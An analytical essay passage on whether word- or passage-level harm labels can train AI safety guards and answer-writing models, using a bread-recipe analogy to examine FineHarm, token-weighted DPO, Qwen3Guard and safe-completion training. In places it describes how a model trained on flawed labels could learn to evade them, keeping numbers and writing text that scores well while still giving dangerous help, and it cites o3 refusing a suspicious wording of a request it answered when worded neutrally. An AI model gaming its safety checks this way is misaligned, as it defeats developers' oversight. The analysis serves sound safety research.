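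The two tasks differ, though. A model may only need to detect unfamiliar vocabulary to separate medicine from everything else, whereas Lee and colleagues' model had to separate hazardous virology questions from harmless ones that use much the same vocabulary. Rathi and Radford's filtered models were also worse than unfiltered ones at distinguishing neurology from infectious disease, which fits this explanation.

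### A subject's words and a working recipe

The words that must be removed from training data to keep a model from learning a subject are not necessarily the words that make an answer helpful. An essay on the history of bread is full of words like "dough", "yeast" and "oven". A filter for baking knowledge should mark them, because a model could learn about baking from them, but the essay would give almost no help to someone who wants to bake a loaf tonight. If baking were dangerous, applying the same labels to answers would make the essay look as dangerous as a recipe.

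A filter can also miss useful text. Rathi and Radford point out that their classifier finds text related to a subject, which is only a stand-in for text that improves a model's ability in it. A passage on how gases expand when heated might help a model understand why bread rises, even if the passage never mentions bread. In an answer, the most useful phrase could be "two hours", which doesn't belong to any subject.

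Filtering also applies to all the training data at once. If it removes "230 degrees" from every cookbook, a model has nowhere else to learn the temperature. But a reader can still look it up in a cookbook if it is missing from a model's answer. The success of filtering therefore doesn't show that deleting the same words from an answer would stop anyone.

Errors can also matter more in a single answer than in training data. A classifier that is wrong about 11% of tokens would mislabel about two words in the twenty-word recipe. In a library with thousands of bread recipes, scattered mistakes may do little harm, because a filter that misses the temperature in one recipe will catch it in most of the others. In a single answer, one of the two mislabelled words could be "yeast", and there are no other recipes to make up for the mistake.

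These experiments removed or marked whole subjects, and mostly tested models on exam questions, where knowing the right fact is usually enough. None of them removed only the quantities from procedures, or only the order of the steps, so they can't show whether dangerous help comes from the details or from how they are arranged.

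## When can labels on passages serve as a training target?

Suppose ten people have to say whether the bread recipe gives an oven temperature, and one says no after overlooking "230 degrees". The other nine votes correct the mistake. Now suppose baking is again the restricted subject, and they have to say whether the word "dough" belongs to the dangerous part of the recipe. Here two people can disagree without either having overlooked anything. Ben says yes because he thinks a beginner needs whole steps, while Ana says no because she thinks the help lies in the quantities.

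The answers about the oven are noisy labels, because a right answer exists and annotators sometimes miss it. The label on "dough" is undefined, because nothing in the recipe or the instructions determines the right label for that single word, even though Ana and Ben agree about the whole answer. A developer can train a model on either kind of label, and nothing in the training process will reveal the difference.

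### What more annotators can fix

If each annotator is right 70% of the time and they err independently, the majority of three is right 78% of the time and the majority of eleven 92%. More votes therefore make a noisy label more accurate, but if the label is undefined, they only make the result more consistent. If 60% of the available annotators think as Ben does, a panel of 101 will vote to mark "dough" about 98% of the time. A second panel from the same pool would almost certainly vote the same way, but the label only records which opinion is more common in that pool. If 60% of the pool thought like Ana instead, panels would vote just as consistently not to mark "dough".

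Chew, Eckman and colleagues (2026), in *From Ground Truth to Measurement*, adapt a model of measurement error from psychology and survey research. The label that annotator *i* gives to item *j* on occasion *t* is

$$Y_{ijt} = \mu_j + \beta_j + \rho_i + \sigma_{ijt}.$$

Here $\mu_j$ is the true label, $\beta_j$ is error from the item being hard or ambiguous, $\rho_i$ is the annotator's lasting tendencies (such as a lack of expertise), and $\sigma_{ijt}$ is error from tiredness or distraction. Averaging over many annotators shrinks the last two terms, provided the annotators' tendencies don't all lean the same way. It doesn't reduce $\beta_j$, so even when a right answer exists, the label can stay wrong however many people give it. For example, if every annotator takes kneading for granted, a hundred of them will miss that the recipe leaves it out.

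For subjective tasks, Chew and colleagues let the true label differ between annotators, so $\mu_j$ becomes $\mu_{ij}$ and averaging over annotators gives only an average opinion. They also offer a way to judge whether a shared true label or separate ones fit a dataset better. They tried it on natural language inference (deciding whether one sentence follows from another), not on harmful text.

*The 'Problem' of Human Label Variation* (2022) gave legitimate differences of this kind their usual name. It uses "variation" rather than "disagreement" because "disagreement" implies that the views can't all be right. *VariErr NLI* (Weber-Genzel, Peng and colleagues, 2024) separated variation from error in two rounds. Annotators first explained each label they gave, then judged whether the labels and explanations were valid. In the recipe example, Ana might well accept Ben's reason for marking "dough",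 and then both labels would stand. Someone who had marked "salt" by accident would have no reason to support that label.

Mistakes by annotators may explain only a minority of their disagreements. *From Noise to Signal to Selbstzweck* (Xu, T.Y.S.S and Plank, 2025) cites an analysis of two datasets in which people had judged the quality of model answers. Annotators disagreed on more than 30% of the examples, and pure error explained fewer than a quarter of those cases.

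*Understanding Annotator Safety Policy with Interpretability* (Oesterling, Ren and colleagues, 2026) distinguishes three causes of disagreement between annotators, each with its own remedy. People who misunderstand or botch the task call for quality control, ambiguous instructions call for clearer ones, and differences in values call for deliberation. A majority vote treats all three alike. The researchers trained simple rule-based models to imitate individual annotators, using a dataset in which 123 people had rated each of 350 conversations. Some raters had made the mistake of calling a conversation unsafe because of what the user said, when the task was to rate the model's reply. Others had objected to replies that changed the subject instead of refusing, and the instructions didn't say whether that was acceptable.

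Ana and Ben's dispute seems to come from unclear instructions, and adding "Assume the reader has never cooked" would settle much of it. But somebody has to decide which reader to assume, and Oesterling and colleagues note that clarifying a policy often requires a value judgement. Expertise may not settle that judgement. *Expert Evaluation and the Limits of Human Feedback* (2026) found that experts who rated the safety of mental-health AI disagreed because they worked from different frameworks.

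### What the FineHarm guard learned

Li and colleagues trained their guard on word labels and whole-answer labels together. During training it has two scorers. One gives each token a harm score as the token arrives, and the other scores the whole answer once it is complete. Training minimises

$$L = \alpha L_{\text{tok}} + (1-\alpha) L_{\text{hol}} + \beta L_{\text{logic}},$$

where $L_{\text{tok}}$ measures errors on the token labels, $L_{\text{hol}}$ measures errors on the whole-answer label, and $\alpha$ sets the balance between them. The last term penalises the two scorers for contradicting each other. It follows from an assumption that harmful tokens occur only in harmful answers.

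The formula for that term actually enforces the converse. If *a* is the score for the whole answer and *m* is the highest score of any token, then

$$L_{\text{logic}} = -\log(1 - a + am).$$

Suppose the whole answer scores 0.9 but no token scores above 0.2. The expression in brackets is 0.28, and the penalty is large. If the highest token score rises to 0.95, the expression is about 0.96 and the penalty nearly vanishes. If the whole answer scores only 0.1 and one token scores 0.95, the expression is 0.995, so a harmful token in a harmless answer adds almost no penalty. The term enforces the rule that every harmful answer contains a harmful token. The token labels enforce the stated assumption, since benign answers in FineHarm contain no words labeled harmful.

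An answer whose parts are dangerous only in combination breaks the rule that the formula enforces. If the recipe is harmful as a whole but none of its words is harmful alone, the guard can still reduce its penalty by raising the score of any token, whether "flour" or "230".

The term improved the guard. Removing it lowered macro F1 from 97.91 to 92.53 for the 1.5-billion-parameter version and from 97.45 to 96.13 for the largest, 7-billion-parameter version.

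Li and colleagues also varied $\alpha$. Performance was relatively poor at zero, where the token labels have no effect, and improved at moderate values of roughly 0.2 to 0.6. They attribute the poor result to frequent false alarms when the guard relies on whole-answer meaning alone. A more mechanical explanation is that they discard the whole-answer scorer after training and use only the token scorer. With $\alpha$ at zero, the only term that still trains the token scorer directly is the logic penalty, which always falls when a token's score rises. Nothing directly trains the scorer to give low scores, so false alarms are to be expected. The result shows that the token scorer needs labels of its own, but it isn't evidence that FineHarm's labels are on the right words.

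A better comparison is with ordinary guards, which are trained only on whole-answer labels. At 1.5 billion parameters, the ordinary guard scored 98.19 on complete answers, slightly above the 97.91 of the guard with token labels, but only 87.79 on unfinished answers. At this size, then, the token labels didn't improve the judgement of complete answers, and all of their apparent benefit was in stopping early. Some of that benefit may come from practice with unfinished text, which the ordinary guard never had in training. At 7 billion parameters, the ordinary guard did worse even on complete answers, scoring 92.75.

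### Labels for the model that writes

A guard model only has to detect harm. Training the model that writes the answers is harder because that model changes its behaviour in response to the labels.

*Towards Minimal Targeted Updates of Language Models with Targeted Negative Training* (Zhang, Ranganath and Tafvizi, 2024) describes a 2023 experiment by Wu and colleagues on fine-grained human feedback. Annotators checked a model's long answers to questions. Labeling passages took them about as long as labeling whole answers, and a model trained on the passage labels did substantially better.

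Targeted Negative Training itself tries to remove unwanted tokens and change nothing else. At each point where an annotator has marked a token, the training aims for

$$p_{\text{new}}(x) \propto \begin{cases} 0 & \text{if } x \text{ is marked} \\ p_{\text{old}}(x) & \text{otherwise.} \end{cases}$$

The marked token's probability goes to zero and is redistributed among the other tokens in proportion to their existing probabilities. Cruder methods lower the marked token's probability without controlling which tokens gain it. One of these methods made the model repeat words 17 times as often on one dataset and 38 times as often on another.

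Suppose that after "Bake it at" in the recipe, a model gives 230 a probability of 0.3, 220 also 0.3, 200 a probability of 0.2, and everything else 0.2 in total. An annotator marks 230, and the model learns never to produce it there. The remaining probabilities are each divided by 0.7, so 220 rises to 0.43 and 200 to 0.29. About 71% of the time, the model now gives another temperature that works for bread. The replacement for a marked insult or invented fact is usually an improvement, but the most likely replacement for a working number is another working number.

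Li and colleagues tried a different method, based on direct preference optimisation (DPO). DPO trains a model on pairs of answers to the same request, one preferred and one rejected. It raises the probability of the preferred answer relative to the rejected one, using the original model as a reference. Ordinarily every token of the rejected answer counts equally. Li and colleagues weighted each one by the harm score $s_t$ that their guard gave it, so that the rejected answer contributes

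$$\gamma \sum_t s_t \log \frac{\pi_\theta(y_t)}{\pi_{\text{ref}}(y_t)},$$

where $\pi_\theta$ is the model in training, $\pi_{\text{ref}}$ is the original, both given the preceding text, and $\gamma$ is a constant. A token with a score of zero drops out. If a rejected answer contained the bread recipe and an omelette, the model would in principle learn to avoid only the bread.

They tested both methods on an uncensored Llama model. GPT-4.1 scored the answers to harmful requests from 1 to 10, where higher is *less* harmful:

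| Category | Before training | Ordinary DPO | Token-weighted DPO |
|---|---|---|---|
| Social bias | 5.29 | 5.57 | 5.64 |
| Pornographic | 3.33 | 4.11 | 5.11 |
| Crime | 1.00 | 1.00 | 1.20 |
| Privacy | 1.60 | 1.00 | 1.00 |
| Emotional harm | 2.30 | 2.60 | 7.20 |
| Physical harm | 3.90 | 5.70 | 3.90 |
| Insult | 7.50 | 6.50 | 7.60 |
| Immoral | 1.10 | 1.30 | 1.90 |

These numbers don't support the conclusion that word labels work for hurtful language and fail for crime, where the harm is more likely to lie in a procedure, even though the agreement figures for insults would lead one to expect that pattern. On insults, token weighting beat ordinary DPO only because ordinary DPO made the model worse, while token weighting left it about where it started. On crime, both methods left the model at or near the bottom of the scale, so the comparison can't show whether the labels were bad or the training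 was too weak to have an effect. On physical harm, token weighting did worse than ordinary DPO and no better than no training.

Emotional harm accounts for 4.6 of the 5.8 points by which token weighting leads when the eight categories are added up. The test also looks very small. In six of the categories, all eighteen scores are multiples of 0.1, as they would be if each were an average over ten answers. If so, a change in two answers could account for the whole difference for insults. The two methods also used different values of $\gamma$, and helpfulness fell slightly, from 5.61 to 5.42. Li and colleagues call this part of their work preliminary.

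Passage labels may be more useful for choosing training data. Developers who adapt a model to their own data can accidentally weaken its safety training, even when the data look harmless. *Token-level Data Selection for Safe LLM Fine-tuning* (2026) found that removing individual harmful tokens from such data produced a safer and more useful model than removing whole examples. It also found that the harmful signal was concentrated in the first tokens of the answers, with more scattered throughout. The first few words of an answer often determine whether the model complies with a request but seldom contain any instructions, so a token can strongly affect what a model learns without being useful to a reader.

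### A category for disputed cases

Developers don't have to label every example "safe" or "unsafe". HaloGuard 2.0 leaves disputed answers out of its training. The Qwen team keeps such answers and labels them "controversial", because the verdict may depend on context or policy.

Few examples had that label to begin with, so the team created more from disagreements between models. As the *Qwen3Guard Technical Report* describes it, the team split the training data in half. On one half it trained strict models, which lean towards "unsafe", and loose ones, which lean towards "safe", by changing the proportions of safe and unsafe examples. These models then labelled the other half, and any example on which strict and loose conflicted became controversial. The team repeated the process with the halves swapped. (The report is inconsistent about which proportions produce which model.)

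A "controversial" label therefore means that an example is close enough to the boundary that a different mix of training data could change the verdict. It doesn't show whether people disagree about the example. A strict and a loose model both trained on FineHarm's labels might agree that "dough" is harmful, even though Ana and Ben would still disagree.

The controversial category exposes differences between policies. When the largest guard treated controversial requests as safe, its F1 was 82.8 on the ToxicChat benchmark and 76.0 on Aegis. When it treated them as unsafe, the scores were 68.9 and 91.4. The boundary between safe and unsafe evidently differs between the two benchmarks, so no single setting would suit both. The report's headline average of 90.0 for requests uses whichever setting did better on each benchmark, while either setting alone averages about 86. A developer would get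 the higher figure only by knowing in advance which setting to use.

This helps when a verdict is disputed, but it doesn't show which passage the dispute is about. Ana and Ben would both call the recipe unsafe, so it would never become controversial.

### Scoring the whole answer

OpenAI's safe-completion training, introduced with GPT-5 in August 2025, does not involve locating the danger. It replaced refusal training, in which a model learns to judge the request and either comply fully or refuse. Yuan and colleagues give the example of a question about setting off fireworks, which might come from someone planning a display or someone building a bomb. OpenAI's earlier model o3 fully answered a neutral version of the question but refused a more suspicious one that asked for the same information.

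Safe-completion training has two stages. In the first, the model imitates examples of reasoning about the safety policy, followed by a direct answer, a high-level answer without operational detail, or a refusal that offers alternatives. In the second, the reward is the helpfulness score multiplied by the safety score. Helpfulness includes indirect help, so a refusal can score well if it includes an explanation and a safe alternative.

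Suppose the full bread recipe scores 1 for helpfulness and 0.2 for safety. Without the temperature, it scores 0.7 and 0.4, and a general explanation of why bread rises scores 0.5 and 1. Multiplying the two scores gives rewards of 0.2, 0.28 and 0.5, so the model learns to give the explanation. No one has to decide whether the temperature or the order of the steps is the dangerous part, and the model doesn't learn which it is.

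OpenAI also changed its definition of unsafe help with wrongdoing. The old definition depended on whether a request sought advice or instructions. The new one depends on whether the answer would "materially lower the barrier to harmful action" through procedures, troubleshooting, sensitive data or ideas. This is close to uplift, and it varies with the reader, as Ana's and Ben's labels do. Someone scoring the whole answer doesn't have to decide which words are responsible, but still has to assume something about who is asking and what they already know.

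Yuan and colleagues compared GPT-5 with o3 on about 9,000 safety-related prompts from ChatGPT. GPT-5's answers were safe 9 percentage points more often for dual-use prompts and 10 points more often for malicious ones. On 620 biology prompts, 14.7% of GPT-5's unsafe answers carried a moderate or high risk of harm, compared with 42.7% of o3's. The two models differ in many ways besides the training method, so these improvements can't all be attributed to it.

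Human reviewers who hadn't seen OpenAI's policy compared two models that differed only in their safety training. They rated 90% of the safe-completion model's answers safe, against 87% for the refusal-trained model. They found the safe-completion model more helpful in 53% of comparisons and the refusal-trained model in 30%. But on malicious requests, an automated grader rated slightly more of the safe-completion model's answers unsafe than the refusal-trained model's.

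Such behaviour proved fragile in later tests. Uppaal and colleagues gave 20 models five wordings of each dual-use request. On average, all five answers were safe for 53% of the requests and all five were unsafe for 21%. For the remaining 25%, safety depended on the wording. Some models also answered unsafely even though they could apparently identify a safer approach. When shown only a request that it had answered unsafely, GPT-5.4 often chose a limited answer or a refusal as the right approach.

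Passage labels could help with that second failure. A single score for a long answer gives a model little information about where a well-intentioned draft went wrong, and a label on the offending sentence would give more, if one sentence is at fault. That sentence may be in an unexpected place, though. The models stayed safe less consistently on requests for explanations or troubleshooting than on requests for plans and procedures. Uppaal and colleagues point out that explanations and troubleshooting answers can do harm by providing a mechanism or a diagnostic detail.

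Developers still use refusals. *ALTSTEER* (2026) keeps the refusal boundary and tries to make answers to requests beyond it more constructive. OpenAI's *Safety overview* (2026) for GPT-6 Astra, released in September, reports safer handling of unsafe requests and fewer needless refusals than with GPT-5.6 Sol, including in severe cases where the danger comes from the context rather than an explicit request. OpenAI also trained the model to refuse more readily when a user has been flagged as high-risk, so the judgement again depends partly on who will read the answer. In a separate account of the launch, OpenAI says its other safeguards now take more account of context across conversations. These changes extend the assessment beyond a single answer, whereas passage labels divide an answer into smaller parts.

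### What a passage label has to do

The argument for training a writing model on passage labels needs three premises:

1. The label has a stable meaning. If two passages carry the same label, they have the same property, even in different contexts.
2. The labels are reproducible. Other competent annotators with the same instructions would mark roughly the same passages.
3. Changing the marked passage changes the outcome, so that a reader who gets the altered answer can do less harm.

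If all three hold, a model that learns to avoid marked passages should become less dangerous.

A label on a phrase alone would be unstable, because "230 degrees" is baking help in a recipe but not in an answer about pottery. Zhang, Ranganath and Tafvizi partly solve this. In their method, marking a token ideally means that the text up to and including it has become unacceptable, so the label takes the preceding words into account and can distinguish the two cases. It can't account for what comes later in the answer, and it can account for what the reader already knows only if the instructions also specify a reader.

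Labels are easy to reproduce when they depend on the form of the words. Annotators told to mark every number would agree almost perfectly, and FineHarm's grammar rule is even more consistent because software applies it. But the form of the words has little to do with whether they help, so efforts to satisfy the second premise can easily undermine the third.

The link to the outcome is the hardest premise to establish, and agreement between annotators can't establish it. The link fails if the model writes 220 instead of 230 and the recipe still works, or if the reader can find the same information in a cookbook. It holds for a planted mistake in a laboratory protocol, where one correction is known to rescue the experiment, and probably for a long genetic sequence that the reader can't get elsewhere. The other two premises also hold in those cases, because the annotators have a definite fact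 to find.

When a premise fails, the model still learns from the labels, but not what was intended. If a passage's meaning shifts with context, the model may learn to avoid mentioning temperatures in general. If the labels aren't reproducible, it learns the habits of the particular labelers. If the passage has no effect on the outcome, it learns to write passages that get good labels while still giving dangerous help.

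### Useful without being right

A training target can be useful without being exactly right. A speed limit of 50 kilometres an hour prevents accidents even though it isn't the true boundary between safe and dangerous driving. Similarly, the FineHarm guard works well on whole answers even though its labels mark the word "dough" as harmful. Forecasting harm doesn't require an exact boundary, and data filters can tolerate labels that cover whole sentences.

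For guards, I think — or rather, anyone who looks at the arithmetic should think — the reply is largely correct.

Suppose a guard flags 30% of the tokens in harmful answers and 1% of those in harmless ones, more or less at random, and stops an answer at the fourth flag. If answers were 100 tokens long, it would stop practically every harmful one and only about 2% of the harmless ones, even if most of its flags were on the wrong words. But it would stop more than half of harmless answers that were 400 tokens long.

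The reply is weaker when the labels train a model that writes answers. A guard's mistakes stay fixed, but training pushes a writing model toward harmful text that the labels miss. If the labels mark "bake" and "dough" but not numbers, the easiest way to avoid the penalty is to drop those words and keep the numbers. Random errors do less damage than a systematic gap, such as a rule that never marks numbers, because they give the model no consistent pattern to exploit.

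It is weakest for editing, because errors in a single answer can't average out over many documents.

A developer could also make an undefined label useful by adopting a convention, which means specifying a reader, choosing a labeling rule and training on the resulting labels. Annotators would then have a right answer to find, and adding more of them would help again. But a high score on held-out labels would show only that the model had learned the convention. The convention is justified only if it makes the model's answers less dangerous, which the developer would have to test by checking what people can do with those answers.
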